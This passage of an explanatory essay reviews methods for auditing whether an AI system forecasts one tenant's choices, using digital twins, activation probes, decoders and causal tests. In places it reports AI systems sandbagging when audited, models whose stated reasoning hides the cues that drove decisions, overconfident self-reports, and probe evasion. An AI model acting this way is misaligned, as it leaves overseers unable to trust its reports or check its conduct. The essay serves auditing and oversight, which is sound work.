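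Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, with 1,784 people whose twins had been given their earlier answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. As the first section reported, the twins were hardly more accurate than versions given only demographics (0.748 against 0.746). A model with no personal information scored 0.734, so the data about each person improved accuracy by only 0.014. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of the demographic versions and by 0.252 from those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

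The twins did better on correlation, and Peng and colleagues explain why with an example that also applies to rents. Suppose Ana would accept an increase of at most 2 percent, and a neighbor with the same demographics would accept at most 4. A group forecast of 3 percent for both is off by one point each time. A forecast of 3 for Ana and 5 for the neighbor is also off by one point each time, but the landlord can use it to see which of them would accept the larger increase.

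The interview-based simulations of Park and colleagues look considerably better, with 72.8 percent of survey answers right against 60.4 percent from demographics. The researchers withheld the question being predicted and removed questions that overlapped with others or with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one scored question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Some of the gain is therefore closer to reading than to forecasting, but Ana's landlord, who has her letters, could learn about her either way. Accuracy also held up with much less text, falling only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview.

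Published figures for this study differ because its earlier version divided accuracy by how consistent participants were with themselves two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites that version as giving 0.86 for interview and survey together and 0.74 for demographics. The current figures, divided in the same way, are about 0.92 and 0.76. The 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, since a few demographic facts alone achieve 0.76.

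Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and their best correlation was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found. Part of the difference is probably because the German test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. A system that has read Ana's answers about her income and savings can predict her answer about her rent more easily than her response to a situation she has never described.

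The harshest critique comes from *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), which compared predictions from four published datasets with the average answer that other participants gave to the same question. The average did better in every comparison, even though it uses no information about the person being predicted.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the average answer | Share of individual differences explained |
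|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey behind the same twins | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The last column measures how well the predictions track the ways people's answers differ from the average. This score can't reach 100 percent, because people change their answers. In the second dataset, where participants answered the same questions twice, the ceiling was 61.2 percent.

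Although these shares are low, the predictions did carry information about the people they were made for. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant with someone else's predictions for the new studies, the share explained fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.04 percent. About half of the information was demographic, since a model that received only demographics explained 2.2 percent. A system can thus predict people less accurately than the average does and still tell one person from another, which matters if the landlord wants to know whom to charge more.

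Two other papers from 2026 had similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioral studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) had four models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person, using that person's social media posts. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. However, these models are much less capable than the one Park and colleagues used, and posts may reveal less than an interview does.

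### The test an auditor needs

These results suggest a test: whether the system beats the group baseline on choices of Ana's that it has not seen. The baseline has the same job here as the floor has when researchers probe a model's internal states. The auditor could proceed like this:

1. Choose questions whose answers nobody has published or given to the system, preferably about decisions that Ana has yet to make.
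2. Fix in advance which facts count as group facts and how to measure accuracy.
3. Compute a baseline from the real choices of other people who share those facts.
4. Collect the system's forecasts, first with only Ana's name and city, then with her letters added.
5. Compare both sets of forecasts with the baseline once Ana has chosen.

The questions should be new as well as private. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins showed a strong bias toward default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the training data included the published result. The questions should also resemble the disputed decision. Park and colleagues found that interviews improved their predictions of survey answers but not of behavior in games played for real money, so a system that fails to predict how someone plays such games may still predict their opinions, and vice versa.

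The choice of group facts can determine the result. If the baseline uses only age and sex, a system that has modeled only the rental market for nurses will appear to have modeled Ana. If it includes her occupation, her building, her child's school and her fight after the flood, she is the only member of the group, so no forecast of her can count as person-specific. The strength of the baseline also matters. Prompting a language model with demographics is convenient, but Park and colleagues got 62.2 percent instead of 60.4 by training a different model on other participants' demographics and answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that a plain average outperformed whole twins.

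Swapping forecasts between people can show where an advantage comes from. Wang and colleagues note that a set of predictions can match a population's averages and spread perfectly even after being shuffled at random among its members. The auditor can swap Ana's forecasts with those for other nurses of her age in the same city. If the swapped forecasts fit her just as well, the originals were not specific to her. Swapping across the whole population would not be enough, because forecasts based on demographics also get worse when a retired man receives those of a young woman. The auditor can also replace the name on the letters. If accuracy drops, the system was using something it associates with Ana's name, beyond what the landlord pasted in.

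Ana may make too few choices to test whether the system can forecast them. Suppose the baseline is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions and the system on 73 percent. With 20 independent questions, the baseline would get 16 or more right by luck about one time in 20, so 16 is a reasonable pass mark. The system would miss that mark about two times in three. The auditor needs roughly 80 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the system's advantage, but Ana signs only one lease a year. Pooling one decision each from 80 tenants would provide enough questions, but it would show only that the system can forecast individual tenants on average, and Ana might be one of those it gets wrong.

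### When the system fails the test

A good score refutes the claim that the system cannot forecast Ana. A poor score can have several causes other than inability, such as refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists fine-tuning models to reject requests for personal information among the company's privacy measures. Such training changes how the model responds to these requests but may leave the underlying association in place. In the models Staufer tested, training to follow instructions raised the memorization rate for every property except sex or gender, for which the rate fell almost to zero. Staufer suspects that added safety constraints caused the drop. An auditor who saw only the trained version could not tell whether the developer had removed the association or suppressed it.

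The auditor may also have prompted the system badly. Kinzinger and Hartmann got higher accuracy from every model when they supplied all of a person's past answers as a raw dialogue instead of a written summary. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same personal records that the language models had received. It explained 9.0 percent of individual differences in the new studies and 15.4 percent in the earlier survey, against 4.4 and 5.3 percent for the language models. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but the records still clearly contained more information about these people than the language models extracted. A better prompt or a newer model might extract it.

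Finally, the system may underperform on purpose. A developer could train it to predict Ana no better than the group baseline, or a system that detects an audit might do so without anyone's instruction. Mostly wrong answers would expose this, because getting only two of 20 yes-or-no questions right takes as much information as getting 18 right. Giving the group's answer every time is much harder to detect, because a system that couldn't predict Ana individually would answer the same way. The auditor's best chance is then to compare Ana with other people. If the system beats the baseline for 50 other tenants with similar files but never for Ana, the difference needs an explanation. But if the company has promised to forecast no tenants at all, and suppresses every forecast during audits, this comparison won't reveal the suppression.

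### Invented profiles and the system's own account

The auditor might instead ask the system to describe Ana, and get a page of confident claims about her habits, finances and attachment to the neighborhood. This is weak evidence of a stored model, because a system can make such claims without any information to support them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 made-up users and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's apartment. A separate model judged whether each of the 143,616 resulting claims went beyond the evidence, and on a sample of them it agreed with a human checker 95 percent of the time. On average, 41.6 percent of a model's claims rested on stereotypes or on nothing. The rate was 27 percent for presents, where the models could use the stated hobbies, and 58 percent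 for apartments, about which they had no information.

An invented profile can still matter to Ana. If the system makes up that she is single and restless, and the landlord prices her lease accordingly, the landlord has used a forecast about her, even though it would fail any test of accuracy. Inventions can also persist. In a small trial with two users, Sun and colleagues had models maintain a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 went from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. It kept the note that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" even after that user described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to preserve earlier notes, which inflates the totals, but a landlord's system might well have similar instructions.

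When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the judge faulted only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences, on average 38.6 percentage points less than in the tasks. An auditor who asks "What can you tell about Ana?" may therefore get a modest, accurate answer from a system that fills her lease offers with guesses. It is better to request a lease offer exactly as the landlord would and then check every statement in it about Ana.

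Sun and colleagues also had each model review its own output for unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 percent of its claims, the lowest rate among the 12 models, while the judge flagged 49 percent, the highest. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58 percent of its own claims and the judge 43 percent. Models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to have more flagged by the judge (a rank correlation of −0.60), although with only 12 models the true relationship could be close to zero. Either way, a company's claims are no more credible because its system reports few guesses about its users. The self-reviews were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For most models, the responses in which the model flagged more claims tended to be those in which the judge did too, so the auditor can use self-reviews to decide which of the system's statements about Ana to check first.

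## Reading a system's internal states

Suppose the company gives the auditor white-box access. While the system writes Ana's lease offer, the auditor can record its activations and search them for a forecast that doesn't appear in the text. The recording is a long list of numbers, so the auditor needs a tool to translate it. The auditor also has to check that the tool's output reflects the system's own processing, because the tool may have inferred it from the prompt.

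### How a probe works

The simplest such tool is a probe, which reads one chosen property. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to find out whether a chatbot represents the kind of person it is talking to. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and four attributes of its users: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For age, they proceeded like this:

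1. They collected conversations with users of known age. Real conversations with such labels were hard to find, so two language models (GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself) played users who were children, adolescents, adults or older adults. This produced 4,000 conversations.
2. They ran each conversation through the chatbot, added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 numbers that one layer of the network computes at the last word.
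3. They gave each of the 5,120 numbers a weight, and adjusted the weights until the weighted sum was high for older adults and low for everyone else. They did the same for the other age groups. The chatbot itself did not change.
4. They tested the probe on the fifth of the conversations that they had kept out of its training.

In a made-up example where the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.1. The probe converts this sum into an estimated probability that the user is an older adult, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−2.1), which gives 0.89.

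The best probes had an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. These figures slightly overstate the probes' accuracy, because Chen and colleagues picked the best layer using the same conversations on which they report the accuracy.

They also trained *control probes*, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. These were a little less accurate (0.91 to 0.96) but better for steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the chatbot answers. When Chen and colleagues steered the chatbot toward contrasting kinds of user, GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user for 93 to 100 percent of the questions. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but said there were no direct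 flights after being steered toward low socioeconomic status. This shows that changing the activations in that direction can change the answer, but not that the chatbot had modeled its user before anyone intervened.

Viegas (2024), one of the paper's senior authors, raised a further doubt in a talk. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status classifies the user as wealthy, but it is unclear whether the probe detects an attribute of the person or only of the words.

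### What the words already give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier only on counts of short word and letter sequences in the same role-played conversations, with no access to the chatbot. The accuracy of such a classifier is the *floor*, the score achievable from simple features of the input alone.

| Attribute | Floor (word and letter counts) | Reading probe | Control probe |
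|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The published probes hardly improve on counting words. To express this as a number, Garg also defines a *ceiling*, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input, and calls the gap between floor and ceiling the *headroom*. A probe's normalized score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

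(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Nobody knows how accurately an ideal reader could infer gender from these conversations, so Garg set the ceiling to 1. The score for gender is then (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 with unrounded figures. The probe seems to close about a quarter of the gap between the word counts' accuracy and the ceiling. But Chen and colleagues tested it on 480 conversations, so its two-point lead amounts to about ten conversations. The word counts' accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.94. The probe would close 45 percent of the gap at the lower end of that interval and none of it at the upper end. The score for education is negative because the probe did worse than the word counts.

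The cues came from the role-played users, since a classifier given only their messages reached a baseline accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98. Some of those cues were unrelated to the attribute. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays a woman or a teenager.

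Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes detect more than the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. That is weak evidence, since deeper layers may only put the same cues in a form that is easier for a probe to read. Still, Garg does not conclude that the chatbot has no model of its user. The role-players revealed the attributes so openly that the probes could add almost nothing to what was already in the text. Better evidence links the activations to what the model does next. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. They found an internal signal whose strength correlated with the change in the models' recommendations, at up to 0.87.

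An auditor looking for a forecast of Ana can use the same scheme. The floor would be the group baseline, and the ceiling would be the accuracy reachable from everything in the prompt, including her letters. Garg proves that the headroom between them can vanish in two ways, and both could happen here. If 98 percent of tenants accept a two percent increase, group facts already predict almost every answer, which leaves little room above the floor. If Ana's letters are all about her garden, they add nothing to the group facts, so the ceiling drops to the group baseline. In either case, no probe score could reveal a person-specific forecast. The auditor should therefore test a decision that similar tenants make differently and that Ana's letters help predict.

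### Real conversations are harder to read

Most people do not write to display their age or income. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own characteristics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other collection has 26,521 conversations by people in India and the United States. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not succeed by learning a particular person's style.

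The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights all groups equally, so a probe that always names the largest group scores low. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probes reached about 40 when distinguishing all the groups and about 70 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing gives about 50.

Even these modest scores may partly reflect what people talked about. In PRISM, job searches came up more often with younger users and elections with older users. A probe that detects the topic of job searches would beat chance at guessing age, even if the model represented nothing about the user. The conversations may also contain little information about the users' characteristics. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven of these characteristics, it did better on only two of them than it would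 have by always naming the most common group.

A probe trained on staged examples may also fail on natural ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. An auditor who trains a probe on prompts like "this tenant will accept six percent" might therefore miss a forecast that the system builds from Ana's letters.

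The two studies also defined a correct answer differently. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the probe's reading with what users reported about themselves, while Holmov and colleagues compared it with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, whether or not those answers were true. They were measuring the model's "belief" about the user, meaning what its answers imply. Both comparisons matter for Ana. If a probe can read from the activations a prediction that she will accept six percent, the system has formed some forecast. The auditor still has to compare that forecast with the group baseline and with what Ana does to find out whether it is person-specific.

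### Decoders that answer in plain language

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second language model, called a *decoder*, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Each training example contains recorded activations, a question about them and the correct answer. Among other things, they used the decoder to uncover hidden instructions that governed a model's behavior. An auditor could ask such a decoder, "What does the system expect this tenant to do?"

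The research lab Transluce applied the method to models of users. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, built the training data for their decoder in four steps:

1. They wrote instructions that told a Llama model something about its user, for example that she is a mother of two, and paired them with a question whose answer depends on it, such as what to wear to a wedding.
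2. They let Llama answer, and had another model judge what the answer assumed about the user. They call this assumption the *revealed belief*. If Llama recommends a dress, it has revealed a belief that the user is a woman.
3. They kept only the examples in which the revealed belief matched the instructions, which left 78,964 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 109,514 for the 70-billion version.
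4. They recorded the activations over the user's question alone, so that the decoder could not get the answer directly from the instructions.

The decoder started as a copy of the Llama model it was meant to read, and learned to answer questions about the user from the recorded activations. Choi and colleagues then tested it on real PRISM conversations, which it had not been trained on. They inferred the model's assumption about the user's gender from its responses to two requests, for a mock encyclopedia entry and a mock obituary. They kept only conversations in which both responses revealed the same gender, so the results don't cover cases where the model's assumption was unstable. The smaller model's decoder identified the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. It matched the gender the model had assumed more often, 73 percent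 of the time.

With the larger model, the decoder was right about gender 47 percent of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26 percent of the time in free conversation and 6 percent with multiple-choice questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, which would make internal readings more valuable to an auditor.

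They also tested whether the model uses what their decoders read. They altered the activations in small steps until the decoder's output changed, say from "female" to "male", and then let Llama continue from the altered activations. Llama's behavior usually changed too when the decoder read every layer, but mostly did not when the decoder read only one middle layer, even though that decoder had been about as good at reading. So if the company tries to remove a forecast of Ana by editing activations until a decoder no longer reports it, the system might still behave as before.

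In a second test, the researchers located a few neurons that influenced which country Llama assigned to its user, including 14 for France. They amplified the France neurons while Llama read a message from someone who starts every day with kimchi stew. Llama became more likely to treat the user as French, and the output of both kinds of decoder tracked the change fairly closely, although neither had been trained on such edits.

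Activations carry much of the input text, and a decoder is a full language model, so it could reconstruct the text and make its own guess instead of reporting the system's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, for some common tests, activations add nothing to what a decoder can get from the input. A decoder that began as a copy of the system would probably also make the same guesses as the system, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The auditor should give the same questions and letters to a copy of the decoder that gets no activations, and count only what the real decoder adds to that copy's answers.

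*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the decoder's reasoning easier to check. An encoder reduces the activations at each word to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder sees only those. Someone who doubts an answer can look up which concepts produced it. On gender and age, two attributes left out of training, this design eventually matched an ordinary decoder that saw all the activations.

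The newest tools for reading activations do not need examples with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two copies of Claude, the company's model, together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description captured more of the activation. The descriptions revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation. They also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian, indicating that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

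The method has two weaknesses that would matter for Ana. Its descriptions often get the theme right but invent specifics. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty may name one of its kings, whom the text never mentions. A description that mentions "a tenant reluctant to move" is therefore more credible than one that mentions Ana or six percent. The rebuilt activations also capture only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals, and a forecast about one tenant could easily be in the part they miss.

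### From "an older woman" to Ana

Reading from a system's internal states that someone is an older woman does not identify her as Ana. The four attributes that Chen and colleagues studied allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. In a city of a million people, a perfect reading of all four would still leave about 14,000 candidates on average, so a prediction based on it would be a group baseline.

Combining more attributes narrows down who a person could be. Holmov and colleagues used 13, including continent, political orientation and emotional state, which allow about 2.8 million combinations. One of these combinations could in principle single Ana out without her name. But the representations they extracted were nearly the same for everybody, with an average similarity of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in exactly the same direction. The part the representations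 shared corresponded to the models' default user, who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. However, Holmov and colleagues had trained their method to keep only information about the 13 attributes, so it could have discarded anything peculiar to one person.

These tools also describe the user, who in Ana's case is her landlord. An auditor who runs an unmodified user-model decoder on the landlord's request for a lease offer may learn what the system represents about the landlord. To learn what it represents about Ana, the auditor would have to retrain the decoder on people discussed in prompts.

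*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looks for signs that a model recognizes a particular name. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each of which ideally stands for one thing. At the last piece of a name, some features responded almost only to entities the model knew, and others almost only to entities it did not know. When the researchers turned up the "known" feature during a question about an invented athlete, the model became more likely to make up an answer. The feature therefore signals familiarity separately from the facts themselves. If it responds to Ana's name, the system treats the name as familiar but may hold no facts about her.

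The auditor should read a language model's activations after a person's surname, or after a description such as "the nurse who fought to stay in her building". Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a full name usually takes several. A model that reads from left to right has not yet reached Ana's surname at the token "Ana", so its activations there can't distinguish her from every other Ana. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most earlier work examined single tokens, and studies how models combine several into one representation.

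To calibrate a familiarity signal, the auditor needs some names that the system certainly recognizes and some that it certainly does not. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests recognition from the outside by giving a model a name with a short description of the person's role, affiliation and field, asking an open question, and crediting only specific facts that the description did not contain. The auditor could check that the internal signal separates names that pass this test from invented ones, then apply the signal to Ana's name. The signal might work even on a system that refuses to talk about private individuals, where the outside test would fail.

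A well-calibrated signal can still mislead when few people are known. Suppose it flags 95 percent of known names and 2 percent of unknown ones, and 10 of a landlord's 1,000 tenants are known. It would flag about 29 names, only nine or ten of them correctly, so a flag on Ana's name would have about a one in three chance of being correct.

Feature labels can also mislead. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the hidden instructions indicated that the user was male, and the active concepts included one labeled as the name "Luis" and another labeled as the token "Jeff". Neither name appeared in the prompt. An auditor who finds an active feature labeled "Ana" should check whether it also responds to other names, such as "Maria" and "Elena".

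There is better evidence that activations can hold facts about named individuals. The probes mentioned in the second section recovered historical figures' death dates from the activations at their names. Garg found that spelling alone explains 60 percent of the variation in those dates, perhaps because names go in and out of fashion. The probe on the largest Llama-2 model explained 83 percent, closing 58 percent of the gap between spelling alone and a perfect prediction. Much of what it read must have come from what the model had learned about these people or their names. But these people are famous enough to have an entry in a reference work, and the probes recovered recorded facts about them rather than forecasts.

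Recognition can also affect a system without appearing in its text. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the names, email addresses and professions of 280 supposed users. The users included well-known AI researchers and invented "twins" with the same employers. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 5 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said. In the main experiments, Claude explicitly mentioned recognizing a user in its reasoning in fewer than 1 percent of trials. The researchers measured behavior, not activations, so they did not find where the recognition takes place. But their results show that an auditor who reads only the system's reasoning could easily miss the recognition.

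None of these tools was built to read a forecast of what one private person will do. An auditor could try to build such a tool by having the system state forecasts for several hundred other tenants, recording the activations just before each answer, and training a probe to read the predicted rent increase from them. The auditor would then apply the probe while the system writes Ana's offer, without asking it for a forecast.

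### When the reader finds nothing

If this probe finds no forecast, the company still hasn't proved that the system made none. The second section's example of the board game Othello, in which Li and colleagues used probes to recover the board from a network's activations, shows why. In Othello, each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and later moves can flip it. Garg's floor for this case was a classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored all the flips, and it got 80 percent of the squares right.

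Garg's first probe missed information about flips that the network did hold. It was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, and it classified only about 74 percent of squares correctly as black, white or empty. That result alone would suggest that the network doesn't keep track of flips. A more flexible probe reached 89 percent, or 45 percent of the headroom, so the linear probe was too simple for these labels. The labels also didn't match how the network represents discs. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found that it represents them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, Garg's linear probe classified about 99 percent of squares correctly and recovered more than 90 percent of the headroom.

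A system's forecast of Ana could be hidden in the same way. The auditor's probe looks for the largest increase she would accept, but the system may instead represent how much harder she is to dislodge than her neighbors, and calculate a figure only when asked. A more flexible probe would cover more possible representations, but it would also be more likely to compute part of the forecast itself, which is the concern Richens and colleagues raised.

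The forecast may also be spread over many words and layers, while the auditor reads only one layer at one word. A dictionary of features may have no entry for it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. The system may also form the forecast only in certain circumstances, so a recording made during a request for a standard lease can't show whether it forms one when the landlord pastes in Ana's letters. Holmov and colleagues add that if a developer suppresses a model's explicit statements about its users, the underlying representation may become harder to inspect.

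A null result is more informative if the auditor first tests the probe on forecasts known to exist. Suppose the system reads letters from 100 invented tenants and states a forecast for each, and the probe detects 95 of the forecasts from the activations. The auditor then runs 100 variations of the landlord's usual request about Ana, and the probe detects nothing. The auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system forms a forecast of this kind in no more than about 3 percent of such requests. This estimate covers only forecasts that the system represents in the same way as those it stated in the test. Developers can also train a model's internal states to evade such probes.

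## Testing whether a forecast influenced a decision

Suppose the auditor's probe finds a forecast that Ana will accept a six percent rent increase. The company admits this but says the forecast did not influence her rent offer. The offer was also six percent, but that is weak evidence of influence, since the landlord may have asked every tenant for six percent to cover rising costs.

A system used a forecast if its decision would have been different had the forecast been different and everything else the same. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define formally what it means for a decision to respond to a variable, and their definition carries over to Ana's offer. Let F be the forecast, R the rent offer and ε all the other circumstances, including the case file, the housing market and any random choices the system makes. The system used the forecast if, for at least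 one value f,

R(ε | do(F = f)) ≠ R(ε)

The right side is the actual offer. The left side is the offer the system would have made in the same circumstances if someone had set the forecast to f by hand, which is what "do" means. If the auditor instead changed the forecast by supplying different letters, those letters might also affect the offer in other ways, such as by including Ana's mention of a repair.

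The auditor may have to try several values for the forecast. Suppose the system gives a discount to any tenant whose chance of accepting the standard offer is below 50 percent, and it puts Ana's chance at 82 percent. Lowering the forecast to 70 percent changes nothing, but lowering it to 40 percent gets her a discount, so the system did use the forecast.

Random variation can also look like influence. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same eight résumés. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap between the two versions' top five jobs was 0.527, about the same as the 0.517 overlap when the researchers sent exactly the same prompt twice. The auditor therefore has to hold the system's randomness constant, or run each version many times and check whether the results differ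 more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version.

### Permitted and forbidden routes

The landlord may have good reasons to treat Ana differently from her neighbors, for example because she always pays on time. A test of whether the offer depends on her at all would catch too much. Everitt and colleagues separate the ways in which a person can affect a decision with *causal influence diagrams*. These show variables as points and direct influences as arrows, with special symbols for the system's decision and for the result that its training rewards. Ana could affect her offer by at least four routes:

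- Ana → payment record → rent offer
- Ana → letters → repairs she needs → rent offer
- Ana → payment record → forecast → rent offer
- Ana → letters → forecast → rent offer

Only the routes through the forecast break the company's promise. Removing the arrow from the forecast to the offer would block just those routes, while hiding the payment record and the letters from the system would block all four.

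A diagram can also show whether training might reward a forbidden route. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented population, race affects which school people attend and school affects their grades, but gender does not. The best predictor ignores gender but can respond to race through the school, even though it never sees race directly. Withholding the school removes the incentive to respond to race. Similarly, deleting a field called "forecast" from Ana's file would achieve little if the system still had her letters and its training rewarded it for the rent it collects. An auditor who relies on the company's diagram will miss any arrow the company left out.

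To measure how much of an effect runs through the forecast, the auditor can borrow from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They work with *path-specific effects*, in which a change spreads only along chosen arrows while everything on the other routes stays as it would have been. With invented numbers, the auditor might run the system three times:

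| Payment record and repairs | Forecast | Increase offered |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tenant's | Typical tenant's | 4.0% |
| Ana's | Typical tenant's | 3.5% |
| Ana's | Ana's | 6.0% |

Ana's good record lowers her increase by half a point, and the forecast raises it by 2.5 points. Comparing her offer with the typical tenant's would show a difference of only two points, which understates the forecast's effect.

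Farquhar and colleagues developed their method to train agents that do not use certain "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences, as a means to an end. In one of their examples, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing a person off the path into a river. Under ordinary training, it learns to push. If training instead scores each action as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way round. The landlord's system could likewise learn to write offers without any reward for making Ana anxious about moving.

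The method removes the incentive, but side effects remain. In a simulated recommendation service, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Without further assumptions, experiments also cannot determine path-specific effects that unfold over several steps. For example, an auditor can rerun one rent offer with a different forecast but cannot rerun ten years of Ana's replies.

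### Swapping the name

If the forecast exists only inside the system, the auditor may be unable to set it directly. A simpler experiment is to swap the name, as already suggested for testing accuracy, and see whether the offer changes when the rest of the case file stays the same.

The system's own explanation cannot replace this experiment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. In one test, these signs alone changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

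If the auditor replaces "Ana" with a man's name, a changed offer may reflect a stereotype about women rather than anything about Ana. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, addressed this problem by pairing each of 995 public figures with up to four control names. These were a name with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a slightly different spelling, and an unrelated name that suggested the same region and gender. They put each name into short texts about an ordinary person and asked three models to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender, using only the text.

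When the text contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity in training, none of them gave a remembered answer. When the text did not mention an attribute, the correct label was "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave that label consistently for occupation, age and country, but GPT-5.6 Luna often did not. With the celebrity's name, it supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than with the unrelated name, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. For example, it labeled Sheryl Crow an entertainer based on a text about long walks and a vegetable garden. Control names that shared only a first name or surname had no such effect, so the model was using information about the individual. Of its unsupported labels, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so checking their accuracy would not have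 exposed the problem.

The gap for occupation also depended on the prompt, rising from 17.0 to 29.3 points when Wang and Song offered a bonus for specific answers. A landlord who tells the system never to leave a field blank may get the same effect.

In a further test, the models rated job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. A celebrity's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, although Gemini had never filled in a missing fact from memory. An auditor who checked only the factual labels would therefore have cleared Gemini too early. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.22 points, but that result did not hold up firmly in the data that Wang and Song had reserved for confirmation.

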